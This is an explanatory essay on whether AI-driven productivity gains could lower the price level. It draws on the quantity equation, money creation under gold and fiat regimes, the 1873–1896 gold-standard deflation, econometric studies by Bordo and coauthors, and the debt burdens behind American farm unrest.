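# Productivity, falling prices and money: what past deflations suggest about advanced AI

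## How output, money and prices are connected

Some forecasters expect AI and robots to raise output faster than the money supply can grow, causing prices in general to fall. Economists have long asked whether prices must fall when machines raise output faster than the quantity of money grows.

The price level is the average price of everything people buy. Statisticians track it with an index, usually the consumer price index (CPI), which covers what households buy, or the GDP deflator, which covers everything a country produces. A relative price is the price of one good compared with the prices of others. Televisions can get cheaper relative to haircuts for decades while the price level rises every year.

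Deflation is a fall in the price level. *Back to the future* (Borio and Filardo, 2004), a study for the Bank for International Settlements (a bank that serves central banks), uses this definition to avoid the word's association with slumps. Disinflation is a fall in the inflation rate, say from 8 percent to 3 percent, so prices still rise, but more slowly. Productivity is output per hour worked. A bakery that made 100 loaves an hour last year and makes 110 this year with the same staff has raised its productivity by 10 percent. This will probably make bread cheaper relative to other things, but whether the price level also falls depends on how much money people spend in total.

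### The quantity equation

The American economist Irving Fisher (1911), in *The Purchasing Power of Money*, illustrated this connection with an imaginary community that has $5 million and spends each dollar an average of twenty times a year, so total spending is $100 million. The community buys 200 million loaves of bread at 10 cents, 10 million tons of coal at $5 and 30 million yards of cloth at $1, which also comes to $100 million. The two totals must match because every dollar a buyer spends is a dollar a seller receives for something. If the quantities of all three goods double while the money and its rate of turnover stay the same, prices must halve on average. Bread could fall to 5 cents, coal to $2.50 and cloth to 50 cents, or some prices could fall by more than half and others by less. If the money also doubles, prices can stay the same.

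Economists today write the relation as

M × V = P × Y

where M is the money supply (cash plus the bank deposits that the public holds, which in American statistics is roughly the measure known as M2), P is the price level and Y is real output, meaning the quantity of final goods and services. P times Y is then nominal GDP, or total spending on final output. V is velocity, the number of times a year that the average unit of money goes on final output. Fisher counted every transaction, including sales of materials between firms; the modern version counts only final output, which is easier to measure.

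For changes from one year to the next, write m, v, p and y for the growth rates of the four quantities:

(1 + m) × (1 + v) = (1 + p) × (1 + y)

If money grows 6 percent, output grows 3 percent and velocity does not change, the price level rises by 1.06 ÷ 1.03 − 1, or about 2.9 percent. People often use the shortcut p ≈ m + v − y, which adds the growth rates of money and velocity and subtracts that of output. It gives 3 percent here, which is close enough for ordinary years, but it is inaccurate when growth rates are large. If money still grows 6 percent but output grows 50 percent, the shortcut gives a 44 percent fall in prices, while the exact formula gives 29 percent. If output grows 10 percent a year, prices fall 3.6 percent. Prices can also fall without an output boom. In the first example, a 3 percent fall in velocity would lower the price level by 0.2 percent.

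The equation is true by definition, because nobody observes velocity directly. Velocity is calculated as whatever value makes the two sides equal, so any combination of money, output and prices will satisfy the equation. The St. Louis Fed's *Velocity of M2 Money Stock (M2V)* (2026), for example, is nominal GDP divided by M2, and it was 1.411 in the first quarter of 2026.

*The Quantity Theory of Money* (1974), a survey from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, lists five conditions that the traditional theory requires of these terms. People must want to hold a stable amount of purchasing power as money, which keeps velocity steady. Changes in money must cause changes in prices, not the reverse. Money must have no lasting effect on output. Disturbances outside the monetary system, such as a new technology or a failed harvest, must mostly change relative prices. The quantity of money must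 not simply respond to the public's demand for it. Mankiw's widely used textbook gives a shorter version, in which labor, capital and technology determine output, the central bank sets the money supply, and, with constant velocity, the two together determine the price level.

Two of these assumptions are important here, and both are shaky. Velocity, for one, is not constant. The St. Louis Fed's series rose by a modest 1.5 percent between early 2025 and early 2026, but velocity can change much more when interest rates are very low. The economist Yi Wen reported in *What Does Money Velocity Tell Us about Low Inflation in the U.S.?* (2014) that velocity fell 69 times as much as predicted after short-term rates had dropped essentially to zero. Government bonds then paid next to nothing, so people saw little reason to hold them instead of money.

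The other doubtful assumption is that the money supply does not respond to demand. Fisher's thought experiment doubles the quantity of goods and keeps the money supply fixed, which is a fair way to isolate one cause. But if firms that produce more also borrow more, and borrowing creates money, the money supply will grow too. Whether this happens depends on the monetary system, and gold and paper money differ sharply in this respect.

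### What one cheaper good does to the price level

Before that, there is a smaller piece of arithmetic, which explains why spectacular price falls in one industry so often leave barely a trace on inflation. A good's contribution to the change in a price index is roughly its share of spending times the change in its price:

contribution = spending share × price change

A good that makes up 1 percent of spending and falls in price by 20 percent a year lowers inflation by 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 percentage points. If inflation would otherwise have been 2.5 percent, it is 2.3 percent.

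The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table 7. Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U)* (2026) lists the weights in the US index: 0.322 percent for computers and related equipment, 0.107 percent for televisions, 0.752 percent for all information technology goods, including smartphones, and 35.238 percent for shelter. If the price of every information technology good halved within a year, the CPI would end up about 0.38 percent lower than otherwise, and a 1.1 percent rise in the cost of shelter would cancel the effect. Even if computers became free, the result would be a one-time fall in the index of about a third of one percent.

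A good with a falling price can pull down the price level for long only if people keep buying more of it, because otherwise its share of spending shrinks. Take the good with 1 percent of spending again, and suppose that people keep buying the same number of units while other prices don't change. After its price falls by 20 percent in a year, its share is down to 0.8 percent, so the next 20 percent cut subtracts only 0.16 points from inflation. If the price keeps falling at that rate, the good subtracts less than 0.03 points in the tenth year. It would keep subtracting 0.2 points a year only if people bought about a quarter more of it every year, so that their spending on it stayed the same.

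This formula is accounting, and it takes the other prices as given. The quantity equation gives a reason to doubt that they stay fixed. A family that saves $200 on a computer still has the $200, and if it spends the money in restaurants, restaurant prices may rise. The Richmond survey reports this argument from quantity theorists: a price fall that starts in one industry is often balanced by rises elsewhere, because total spending has not changed. The argument is partly right, but it goes too far if it means that productivity cannot affect the price level at all. When the family pays less for its computer and also eats out more, the economy has produced more real output. With M × V constant, a larger Y means a lower P. P falls only in line with the gain in total output, and one small industry contributes little to that total.

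### Creating money under gold and under fiat money

Under a gold standard, the government promises to exchange its currency for a fixed weight of gold. The United States kept the price at $20.67 an ounce from 1834 to 1933. The economist Lawrence Officer describes in *Gold Standard* how such a system creates money. A miner or importer brings gold to the mint or the central bank and receives coin or banknotes at the official price. The central bank, or a treasury acting as one, can also issue notes and deposits by lending or buying securities, so it owes more than it holds in gold. These notes and deposits, together with the coin in circulation, make up the monetary base. Commercial banks keep some of the base as reserves and make loans, which create deposits several times as large as the reserves.

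In a hypothetical example, a central bank owns $100 million in gold and must hold 40 cents of gold for every dollar it issues. The monetary base can then be at most $250 million. If the public holds 20 cents in cash for each dollar of deposits and banks hold 10 cents in reserves, the money supply is (1 + 0.2) ÷ (0.2 + 0.1) = 4 times the base, or $1 billion. At those ratios, 2 percent more gold supports 2 percent more money. If output doubles, keeping prices steady requires twice the gold, a faster turnover of money, or ratios that let each ounce of gold support more money.

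The economic historian Michael Bordo notes in his Econlib article on the gold standard that new production adds only a small fraction to the existing stock of gold. A single country can also gain gold through trade, since faster growth lowers its prices, its exports sell better, and gold flows in from abroad to pay for them. The world as a whole cannot import gold, but it can support more money with each unit of gold, so the gold stock limited the money supply without fixing it. Officer reports that gold coin fell from 17 percent of the money supply of eleven major countries in 1885 to 10 percent in 1913.

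Fiat money is money that nobody can redeem for a commodity. Three economists at the Bank of England explained how it is created in the Bank's *Quarterly Bulletin* (2014), and their account differs from the one in many textbooks. Most money is bank deposits (97 percent of it in Britain at the end of 2013), and commercial banks create deposits when they lend. Suppose a bank approves a mortgage of £200,000. It credits the borrower's account with a new deposit, rather than passing on a saver's money, and records the loan as an asset of the same size. The economy now has £200,000 more money. When the borrower pays the seller of the house, the deposit moves to the seller's bank, and the two banks settle up with reserves, which are banks' own deposits at the central bank. If the seller uses the money to pay off a bank loan, the new money disappears.

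Reserves do not limit this process, because in normal times the central bank supplies as many as banks want and sets their price, the interest rate. When it cuts that rate, banks charge borrowers less, people borrow more and the money supply grows. Banks can still lend only if they find borrowers who will repay, hold enough capital to satisfy regulators, and earn more on the loans than they pay for funds. The Bank of England economists regard monetary policy as the ultimate constraint, because the interest rate determines how much borrowing is worthwhile.

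When the interest rate is already near zero, a central bank can create money without waiting for people to borrow. For example, it might buy £1 billion of government bonds from a pension fund. The fund's bank credits the fund with a £1 billion deposit, and the central bank credits that bank with £1 billion in reserves. The public now holds £1 billion more in money and £1 billion less in government bonds. The central bank hopes the fund will not want to keep so much money on deposit and will buy shares or company bonds, which would raise their prices and make it cheaper for companies to raise funds.

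Fiat money has no physical limit because each step in creating it is a bookkeeping entry. Bernanke (2002) illustrated this with a parable in *Deflation*, a speech he gave as a governor of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. An alchemist finds a way to make unlimited gold at almost no cost and announces that he will begin within days. The price of gold collapses before he has sold an ounce. A government that issues paper money can likewise create unlimited amounts of its own currency at almost no cost, and Bernanke concluded that a determined government can always generate higher spending and positive inflation.

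That conclusion is stronger than the bookkeeping alone can support. A central bank can raise M without limit, but deflation ends only if M × V rises, and the people who receive the new money may hold it instead of spending it, as they did in the episode Wen describes. Asset purchases can also undo part of their own effect, because companies that find it easier to sell bonds may use the proceeds to repay their banks, and repayment destroys deposits. Bernanke granted that nobody had much experience in judging how much new money was needed. His underlying logic is still hard to escape, because a government that could create money endlessly without raising prices could buy everything for nothing. So under fiat money, forecasting that output will grow faster than money means forecasting what borrowers, banks and central banks will choose to do, and how quickly.

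### Deflation from more output and deflation from less spending

The price level equals total spending divided by output, so it can fall for two reasons. In supply-driven deflation, output grows faster than spending. If output rises 6 percent and spending rises 3 percent, prices fall 2.8 percent while people have more goods and sellers take in more money. In demand-driven deflation, spending shrinks. If spending drops 5 percent and output drops 2 percent, prices fall 3.1 percent, and sales, production and probably employment are all down. The CPI would fall by about the same amount in both cases, so telling them apart requires data on output and spending.

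Bernanke thought that deflation almost always comes from a collapse in spending. In a footnote he allowed that rapid productivity gains might also cause it, but said that this would go with a boom and that he knew of no unambiguous example. Michael Bordo, John Landon Lane and Angela Redish studied the late nineteenth century. According to the summary of their work in the NBER's *Good versus Bad Deflation* (2004), falling prices in the United States, Britain and Germany reflected both expanding supply and a shortage of money, and the shortage of money did little harm to output. The two causes often occur together, so a label such as "supply-driven" describes which one dominates. Even the most benign deflation is partly monetary, because output can outpace spending only if the monetary system lets spending lag.

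### A loan and a wage

A shopkeeper who borrows $10,000 for a year at 3 percent will owe $10,300. If prices rise 2 percent, as both parties expected, the repayment will buy what about $10,100 bought when the loan began. If prices fall 10 percent instead, it will buy what $11,444 bought then, so the borrower pays about 14 percent interest in real terms. The lender gains what the borrower loses if the borrower can repay, but otherwise the lender loses too. Fisher later made this mechanism the core of a theory of depressions, in which debtors sell goods to raise cash and so push prices down further.

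If prices fall 10 percent and a worker's wage stays at $1,000 a week, the wage buys 11 percent more. The worker is better off for as long as the job lasts, but the employer now sells each unit for 10 percent less. If new machines let the worker make 11 percent more units, revenue per worker is about the same as before (0.9 × 1.11 ≈ 1). The employer can then pay the old wage, and the whole gain from the machines reaches the worker through lower prices. If productivity has not changed, revenue per worker falls 10 percent while the wage stays the same, so the employer must cut pay, which workers resist, or cut jobs.

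Higher productivity helps the shopkeeper in a similar way. A shopkeeper who sells 11 percent more goods at 10 percent lower prices takes in about as many dollars as before and can still meet the loan payments. Debtors and employers get into trouble when their prices drop without any gain in their own productivity. An economy can contain both groups at once, since new machines reach some trades before others.

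If the shopkeeper and the lender had both expected the 10 percent fall, they would have agreed on a lower interest rate, and neither would have gained at the other's expense. According to the NBER summary, unexpected deflation is the damaging kind. But there is a limit to how far an interest rate can adjust.

### The real interest rate and the zero lower bound

The real interest rate is the interest rate minus expected inflation. At a 5 percent rate with 2 percent expected inflation, borrowing costs 3 percent in real terms. Expected deflation adds to the cost. At a 1 percent rate with prices expected to fall 2 percent, the real rate is also 3 percent. Bernanke gives the extreme example of a loan at zero interest while prices fall 10 percent a year, which he notes happened in the early 1930s. The borrower's real cost is then 10 percent, so money can be very tight even when the interest rate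 is zero.

The rate cannot go much below zero, because lenders can hold cash instead, and cash loses nothing in dollar terms. Economists call this limit the zero lower bound. The rate can go slightly below zero because storing large amounts of cash safely costs money. A central bank may also stop cutting before the rate reaches zero, as the Bank of England did when it treated 0.5 percent as its floor after the financial crisis of 2008.

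Suppose firms will invest enough to keep everyone employed only if the real interest rate is 1 percent. With expected inflation of 2 percent, the central bank can achieve this by setting its rate at 3 percent. With expected deflation of 4 percent, it would need a rate of minus 3 percent. The lowest rate it can set is zero, which leaves the real rate at 4 percent, so firms invest too little. This is one reason central banks aim for a little inflation, generally between 1 and 3 percent according to Bernanke, rather than a stable price level.

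The same 4 percent deflation is less of a problem if it comes from a productivity boom. When new machines are very profitable, firms may be willing to borrow at a real rate of 6 percent, and the central bank can set its rate at 2 percent, which leaves it room to cut.

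## Falling prices under the gold standard, 1873 to 1896

Between 1873 and 1896 the price level fell in most of the countries that used gold as money, while railways, steamships and steel mills made many products cheaper to produce. Economists who think that a productivity boom can lower prices without doing harm often point to these years. But witnesses before British parliamentary committees and royal commissions at the time overwhelmingly described conditions as bad, according to the blog essay *The 'Great Depression' of 1873-1896* (2018). The British called the period the Great Depression until people began using that name for the 1930s.

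### Output, money, prices and wages

Bordo and Redish (2003), in *Is Deflation Depressing?*, give output, prices and money for the United States and Canada at a few dates, which translate into these average yearly changes:

| Percent per year | US 1870–80 | US 1880–96 | Canada 1870–80 | Canada 1880–96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real output | 6.7 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Real output per person | 4.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
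| Price level | −2.2 | −1.4 | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| Money supply | 4.2 | 4.9 | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| Total spending | 4.4 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Velocity | 0.1 | −3.7 | −0.7 | −3.3 |

The last two rows follow from the quantity equation. The price changes come from the price levels that Bordo and Redish list. The yearly rates they print for the United States, 1.8 and 1.1 percent, are too small to match those levels.

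In the United States in the 1870s, output grew faster than money, people spent each dollar about as often as before, and prices fell, as the theory of supply-driven deflation predicts. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz, who wrote the standard monetary history of the United States, also attributed the rapid fall in prices to unusually fast growth of output combined with unusually slow growth of money, in a passage quoted in a Mises Daily article.

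The United States did not return to gold until January 1879. During the Civil War the government had issued paper dollars that nobody could exchange for gold at the old rate, and it meant to restore that rate. Bordo and Redish put the American dollar at about 75 Canadian cents in 1870, and by 1880 the two currencies were equal. A rise of that size is enough to account for the entire fall in American prices over the decade, and Canadian prices ended the decade where they began. Other estimates of the dollar's 1870 discount are smaller, and would account for more than half of the fall. Bordo, Erceg and colleagues (2007), in *Three Great American Disinflations*, treat the postwar deflation as a deliberate monetary contraction, like the one that followed the First World War. Output grew so fast that the government could restore the old rate without shrinking the money supply, but to do so it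 kept money growing more slowly than output.

Consumer prices fell more slowly after the return to gold, by about 1 percent a year from 1879 to 1896, compared with about 3 percent a year from 1873 to 1879. The blog essay *What’s Wrong with the Price-Specie-Flow Mechanism, Part II* (2017) quotes Friedman and Schwartz's figures showing that from 1879 to 1882 the money supply rose by more than 50 percent and output in current prices by more than 35 percent.

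The years from 1880 to 1896 fit the theory much less well. The American money supply grew almost twice as fast as output, but prices fell anyway because people spent each dollar less often. Americans held about 24 cents in cash and deposits for every dollar of yearly income in 1880, and about 43 cents in 1896. One likely reason is that banks were spreading, so more people had somewhere to keep a deposit. Falling prices also rewarded holding money. Total spending grew more slowly than the population, and the average American's money income fell about 16 percent. If productivity growth alone had caused the fall in prices, real income would still have risen quickly, but output per person rose less than 5 percent in sixteen years. The dates exaggerate the slowdown because 1896 was a slump year soon after the banking panic of 1893, but spending was weak even allowing for that.

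Laurence Siegel, an economist reviewing a new history of the crash of 1873, disagrees with the gloomier accounts of its aftermath. In Advisor Perspectives' *The Market Crash of 1873 and the Depression That Wasn't*, he calls the period a deflationary boom and notes that American output more than tripled over the last third of the century, with no yearly fall until the 1890s. That is a fair description of the century's last three decades as a whole, but not of the five years after the crash. The Mises Daily article cites an index of American industrial output (with 1900 as 100) that stood at 29 in 1873, 28 in 1874 and 32 in 1878, a rise of about 10 percent over a period when the population grew by about 14 percent. Siegel himself reports an estimate that unemployment peaked at 8.25 percent in 1878, and mentions others as high as 14 percent. After 1878 the index climbed quickly, to 47 in 1884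 and 57 in 1886, despite another financial panic in 1884.

The size of the fall in prices depends on the index and the dates chosen. Siegel's consumer price series falls by half between 1873 and 1896, but for these years it relies on wholesale prices, which swing more than the prices households pay. The price levels in Bordo and Redish, which cover everything the country produced, fall 36 percent from 1870 to 1896. For Britain, *The agricultural output of England and Wales 1925*, an official report, puts the fall in wholesale prices between 1871–75 and 1894–98 at 40 percent. Saul (1969) points out in the chapter *Prices* that British wholesale prices peaked in 1873 and reached their trough in the mid-1890s, so the usual dates run from the top of a long swing to its bottom.

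Measured by the price of all output, Britain and Germany had milder deflations than the United States. British output and the British money supply both grew roughly 2 percent a year. German output grew closer to 3 percent a year, and Germany's money supply grew the fastest of the three countries over the whole period from 1880 to 1913.

Money wages fell early and then held up. In Britain they dropped between 1875 and 1879, then stayed level or rose, even in the recessions of 1884–85 and 1891–93, according to the blog post *British Money Wages in the 1873–1896 Deflation* (2014), which uses an index that the statistician George Wood compiled in 1909. Wood's index did not pass its 1870s level until the 1890s, according to the book chapter *The Great Depression, 1873-96* (2016). A worker whose wage was the same in the mid-1890s as twenty years earlier could buy a third more with it if prices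 had fallen by a quarter. American money wages outside farming fell by about a fifth between 1873 and 1879 and recovered by about 1890, so real wages rose there too, mostly after 1880. German money wages followed a similar path. Siegel overstates the gain when he writes that American real wages rose almost as much as total output. That would mean they roughly tripled, but output per person rose by only about 54 percent between 1870 and 1896.

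Steady wages and falling prices helped workers who kept their jobs and hurt employers whose own productivity had not improved. British businessmen were complaining of shrinking profits by the late 1880s. Many of the witnesses who told the royal commissions that times were bad represented business or farming.

### Which goods became cheaper, and why

Augustus Sauerbeck, a London wool trader, compiled the price index that British contemporaries relied on, setting the average of 1867 to 1877 at 100. By 1896 the index stood at 61. Grain and other plant foods had fallen to about 53, textiles to 54, sugar, coffee and tea to 59, and minerals to 63, while meat and dairy produce had fallen only to 73. A quarter of British wheat (eight bushels) sold for 58 shillings 8 pence in 1873 and 26 shillings 2 pence in 1896. American steel rails fell from about $120 a ton to $28 over the same years, partly because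 the paper dollar recovered its value against gold.

Steel rails are the clearest case of an invention lowering a price. Steelmakers had once made steel in small batches, which took days and a great deal of fuel. Henry Bessemer's converter turned several tons of molten iron into steel in about twenty minutes by blowing air through it to burn off the carbon, which also supplied the heat. From 1879 another process let steelmakers use ores rich in phosphorus, including the large deposits in Lorraine, then part of Germany. Steel rails lasted many times as long as iron ones and carried heavier trains. The American network grew from about 53,000 miles in 1870 to more than 160,000 in 1890, and the cost of moving a ton of freight one mile fell by about half.

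Early steamships needed so much coal for long voyages that they could carry little cargo. The compound engine used the same steam twice, first at high pressure and then at low pressure, so ships burned far less coal and had more room for cargo. The Suez Canal, which opened in 1869, shortened the route to India. Meanwhile, settlers ploughed up the American prairies. American farmland grew by about half between 1870 and 1890, and mechanical reapers and binders let a family harvest much more of it.

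These changes brought cheap grain to Europe. Wheat cost about 58 percent more in Liverpool than in Chicago in 1870, and about 18 percent more in 1895. The narrower gap explains much of the fall in British bread prices, but it cannot explain a fall in prices everywhere, because cheaper freight lowers the price British buyers pay and raises the price Illinois farmers receive. Wheat prices fell in Chicago too, so something else must also have lowered them, whether new land, better machines or a change in the value of gold.

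### Too little gold

Because the gold standard fixed the price of gold in dollars and pounds, gold could become dearer only if everything else became cheaper.

Demand for gold rose in the 1870s as several large countries moved to the gold standard. Germany adopted it at the start of the decade, France in effect did so when it stopped coining silver freely, and the United States followed in 1879. Bordo and Redish put the world's gold output at about 6 million ounces a year from 1870 to 1893, worth about $124 million at the American price, with no upward trend until the discoveries of the 1890s. Suppose the countries on gold produce 100 units of goods, and new members raise the total to 140 while the gold stock stays the same. Unless someone finds a way to economise on gold, prices must fall by 29 percent (1 ÷ 1.4 = 0.71), even if productivity does not rise.

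People did find ways to economise on gold. In *Deflation, Productivity Shocks and Gold*, Bordo, Landon-Lane and Redish (2010) put gold and silver coin at two-thirds of the French money supply in 1880 and one-third in 1913, with banknotes and deposits making up the rest. In the United States, growth in the monetary base accounted for only about two-thirds of money growth between 1875 and 1917. Much of the remainder came from people holding less cash and more deposits. The money supply therefore grew even though gold was scarce, but not fast enough to keep prices steady, given how much money people now wanted to hold.

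### Wells, Giffen and Marshall

Economists argued over these two explanations while prices were still falling. David Wells, a former US special commissioner of revenue, argued in *Recent Economic Changes* (1889) that rising productivity explained the fall. He examined commodities one at a time, including sugar, copper, petroleum and quinine, and found for each a new source, a new process or a cheaper route that seemed enough to explain the lower price. He also noticed that handmade goods had hardly become cheaper, whereas he thought a shortage of gold should have lowered all prices together.

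Robert Giffen, the chief statistician of Britain's Board of Trade, blamed falling prices on a shortage of gold. His best argument was that inventions had also been lowering costs before 1873, yet prices had risen in those years because gold was pouring in from California and Australia. In the 1870s, the growth of money incomes slowed, which could be explained by more countries competing for a flat supply of gold but not by progress in production.

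The official report on British farming later supported Giffen's view. It attributed the large swings in farm prices mainly to changes in the purchasing power of money, even though Wells's explanation looked strongest for wheat.

Wells's evidence explains why wheat became cheap relative to haircuts, but not why the average of all prices fell. The quantity equation implies that when an economy's factories improve, it can have level prices and rising wages, or falling prices and level wages, depending on how fast the money supply grows. Giffen attributed the deflation to a flat supply of gold, but that lowers prices only if the demand for money is growing, and it grew mainly because output did. Without railways, the same supply of gold would have led to less deflation.

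Interest rates had been high while gold was plentiful and prices rose, and they fell after 1873. Those who doubted that a shortage of gold had caused the fall in prices argued that borrowing would not have become cheaper if money were scarce. But lenders who expect prices to fall accept lower rates, so low rates would be expected in a long deflation whatever its cause.

Alfred Marshall, the leading British economist of the day, told the royal commission on gold and silver in the late 1880s that he could see depressed prices, interest and profits, but no considerable depression in anything else. He also explained that whether gold had become more valuable depended on the measure, since a pound bought much more wheat than it had in 1873 but about the same amount of labour. He still thought falling prices did some damage, because wages and debts adjust slowly, which reduces the profits of manufacturers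 whose selling prices drop first.

### Separating money from supply

More than a century later Bordo, Landon-Lane and Redish tried to settle the question with statistics. Their NBER paper of 2004 uses annual figures on prices, output and broad money for the United States, Britain and Germany from 1880 to 1913. It starts from a simple forecasting equation:

Δy(t) = α + B₁Δy(t−1) + B₂Δy(t−2) + ε(t)

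Here y lists the price level, output and the money supply for one country in one year, and Δ means the change from the year before. The constant α holds the average growth rates, and B₁ and B₂ describe how changes in the previous two years affect this year's changes. The forecast error ε mixes the effects of different causes. Prices may be 2 percent below the forecast because of a good harvest, a shortage of gold, or both.

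To unmix them, the economists assume that each error combines three separate shocks, to money, to supply and to other demand. They need nine numbers to describe how three shocks affect three variables on impact, and the data supply only six, the variances and covariances of the errors. The other three must come from theory. Bordo, Landon-Lane and Redish got them by ruling out certain lasting effects:

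| Shock | Lasting effect on prices | Lasting effect on output | Lasting effect on money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money supply | estimated | estimated | estimated |
| Supply | zero by assumption | estimated | estimated |
| Other demand | zero by assumption | zero by assumption | estimated |

They attribute the zero in the supply row to the gold standard, because the gold that a more productive country earns through trade raises its money supply until its prices return to the world level.

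They pooled the three countries after a test found no significant differences in how the countries responded, and then computed how prices and output would have moved with only one kind of shock at a time. In all three countries, the path of prices with money shocks alone closely tracked the actual path. Supply shocks lowered prices for a while, but the effect was too small to matter. Supply shocks did explain virtually all the movement in output in Britain and Germany and most of it in the United States, where money shocks also had a noticeable effect in some years. Adding the world gold stock to the equation changed little. A 1 percent rise in gold eventually raised prices and money by 1 percent and left output unchanged, consistent with theory. In the deflationary years, gold and domestic money shocks each explained part of the movement in prices.

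The economists concluded that the deflation was "primarily good" because the shocks that lowered prices barely affected output. They argued that producers responded to weak spending by cutting prices rather than production. They were less sure whether people had expected the deflation. They inferred from the small effect on output that people largely had, but later suggested that the deflation was unpopular because people largely had not.

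These results are weak evidence against Wells's explanation, because the economists assumed that supply shocks cannot change prices permanently. That assumption is reasonable for one country, but it fails if railways and steel raise output in all the gold countries at once, because the world as a whole cannot import gold. World prices would then fall and stay down, at least until low prices encouraged more gold mining. The model would count that fall as a money shock, because only money shocks can change its prices permanently. The economists say their money shock can be interpreted as a shock to the world price level, and they find that money shocks were correlated across the three countries, as were supply shocks.

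The equation has a constant for each country and, in the full sample, a separate one after 1896. These constants set a trend, and the computed paths measure departures from it. Most of the steady deflation of 1 or 2 percent a year is therefore part of the trend. The shocks explain why prices fell faster in some years than in others, but they explain much less about why prices fell for two decades.

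The separate estimate for the deflationary years rests on very little data. The period from 1880 to 1896 covers 17 years, and computing changes and lags uses up three of them. That leaves 14 observations for each of the three countries, or 42 in all. From these the economists estimate six coefficients and three country constants in each equation, then calculate the long-run effect of each shock. They warn that their margins of error are probably too narrow.

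The study is more convincing about output than about causes. Whether scarce gold, cheap steel or both lowered the world price level in these years, the resulting price movements had little effect on production in Britain or Germany.

### Canada, France and Beckworth

Bordo and Redish had used much the same method a year earlier on the United States and Canada, from the 1870s to 1914. They chose the pair because neither country had a central bank that could shield it from events abroad. They calculated how much of the error in forecasting prices and output five years ahead came from each kind of shock. Money shocks accounted for 81 percent of the forecast error for American prices and 86 percent for Canadian prices. Supply shocks accounted for 77 percent of the forecast error for American output and 76 percent for Canadian output.

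Bordo and Redish acknowledged the difficulty with supply shocks. Earlier researchers had used a simpler model, with only prices and output, in which a supply shock was any shock that changed output permanently. That model placed no limit on how supply could affect prices, so it could have shown a deflation caused by productivity. But in its results favourable supply shocks raised prices permanently, when a better harvest or a cheaper way to make steel should lower them. Bordo and Redish suspected that the simpler model had not separated demand from supply, so they added money. They also report that setting the effect of supply on prices to zero, as their own model does, did not bind for the United States. This counts somewhat against Wells, though it does not remove the problem of a productivity boom that all countries share.

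In Canada, a money shock changed output permanently, contrary to the standard theory, while in the United States the effect wore off within about two years. Canadian banks held fewer reserves and made more loans than American ones, and Bordo and Redish speculated that a shortage of money therefore reduced credit more in Canada. In the 2004 study, which covered a different set of countries and used data starting in 1880, the American effect also did not wear off completely. This sensitivity to the sample is a reason for caution about the claim that money had no lasting effect on output.

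In 2010 Bordo, Landon-Lane and Redish added France and allowed for the effect of each country's own gold stock. They renamed the first shock a "world price level shock", which better describes what the method can detect. They found that in Britain, France and Germany supply determined output and money was neutral, affecting prices but not production. In the United States they found both supply-driven and demand-driven deflation, which is consistent with the fall in American spending per person after 1880.

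*The Postbellum Deflation and its Lessons for Today* (Beckworth, 2007) gives productivity a larger role. David Beckworth, an American monetary economist, studied the United States after the Civil War, and later called its deflation "largely benign" in *Deflation Isn't Always Dangerous*. He reasons that when productivity rises, costs fall along with prices, which protects profit margins and borrowers, and interest rates stay away from zero.

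Beckworth's *Aggregate supply-driven deflation and its implications for macroeconomic stability* gives money a role in benign deflation, which it defines as a rise in supply that monetary policy does not accommodate, so that prices fall while total spending stays stable. The American 1870s fit this definition, since spending grew 4.4 percent a year. The years from 1880 to 1896 are doubtful, because spending rose more slowly than the population and output per person hardly grew. Much of the disagreement between Beckworth and the Bordo studies is about wording, since when output outgrows money, one can describe the same numbers as fast growth in output or as money failing to keep up.

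Neither side disputes that the money supply grew throughout, that output grew faster than spending, or that the large gold economies all kept growing through more than twenty years of falling prices. It is less clear that the deflation did no harm. After 1896, when new gold turned deflation into inflation of about 2 percent a year, American growth rose to 4.4 percent and Canadian growth to 6.5 percent. Bordo and Redish attribute the timing mostly to coincidence, and settlers were moving into Canada's western wheat lands in large numbers. But their study did not examine whether falling prices had slowed growth by making debts heavier. American farmers, who had borrowed in dollars and sold wheat at half the old price, were sure that falling prices had done so.

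## How the fall in prices changed money, 1873 to 1913

American farm incomes were probably not falling in the late nineteenth century, yet farmers started one movement after another to change the country's money. James Stewart's *The Economics of American Farm Unrest, 1865-1900* traces these movements from the Greenback Party of the 1870s, which wanted more paper money, to the People's Party, or Populists, of the 1890s. By then the main demand was free silver, the right of anyone to have silver coined into dollars at the mint.

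### Debts, crops and wages

Suppose a corn farmer borrowed $1,000 in 1873 for five years at 10 percent, a rate that many farmers paid. Corn sold for 48 cents a bushel that season and an acre yielded about 23 bushels, so the debt was worth the crop from 91 acres. In 1878 corn sold for 31 cents and an acre yielded about 26 bushels. Repaying the $1,000 took the crop from 123 acres, and the $100 of yearly interest had risen from 208 bushels of corn to 323. Measured in corn, the farmer paid about 20 percent a year.

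Corn became cheaper relative to other goods in those years, so deflation explains only part of that burden. The table shows what the same loan cost measured against the price of everything the country produced. It uses the economist Christina Romer's estimates, which *Greenback Resumption and Silver Risk* (Calomiris, 1992) reprints.

| Years of the loan | Change in the price level | What the $1,000 repaid was worth in dollars of the first year | Real interest rate per year |
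|---|---|---|---|
| 1873–78 | −18% | $1,223 | 14.5% |
| 1886–91 | 0% | $1,001 | 10.0% |
| 1891–96 | −12% | $1,130 | 12.7% |
| 1898–1903 | +13% | $886 | 7.4% |

A farmer who borrowed in 1886 lost nothing to deflation, although anger was building on the plains by 1891. Stewart gives other reasons to doubt that falling prices alone explain the farmers' revolt. Farm prices fell no faster than other prices over the whole period. Most mortgages ran for less than five years, so borrowers and lenders could often see price changes coming. Interest rates were two to three percentage points higher on the frontier than in the Northeast, but frontier lenders also lost more to drought and default.

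According to Stewart, most economic historians now blame the farmers' unrest on risk. Farmers who had once fed themselves were selling into a world market, often from land with unreliable rain, and a poor harvest at home no longer guaranteed a good price. Unrest was greatest where prices and yields varied most and where lenders foreclosed most often. But debt and risk are hard to separate, because a farmer who owed a fixed number of dollars could lose the farm after one bad year. *Populists at the Polls* (Eichengreen, Haines and colleagues, 2019) compared county votes in the 1896 election and found that the free-silver candidate did well where interest rates were high, railways were scarce and crop prices had dropped.

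Cotton growers fared especially badly. They earned less from 24 million acres in 1894 than from nine million in 1873, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *The Plight of Farmers and the Rise of Populism*.

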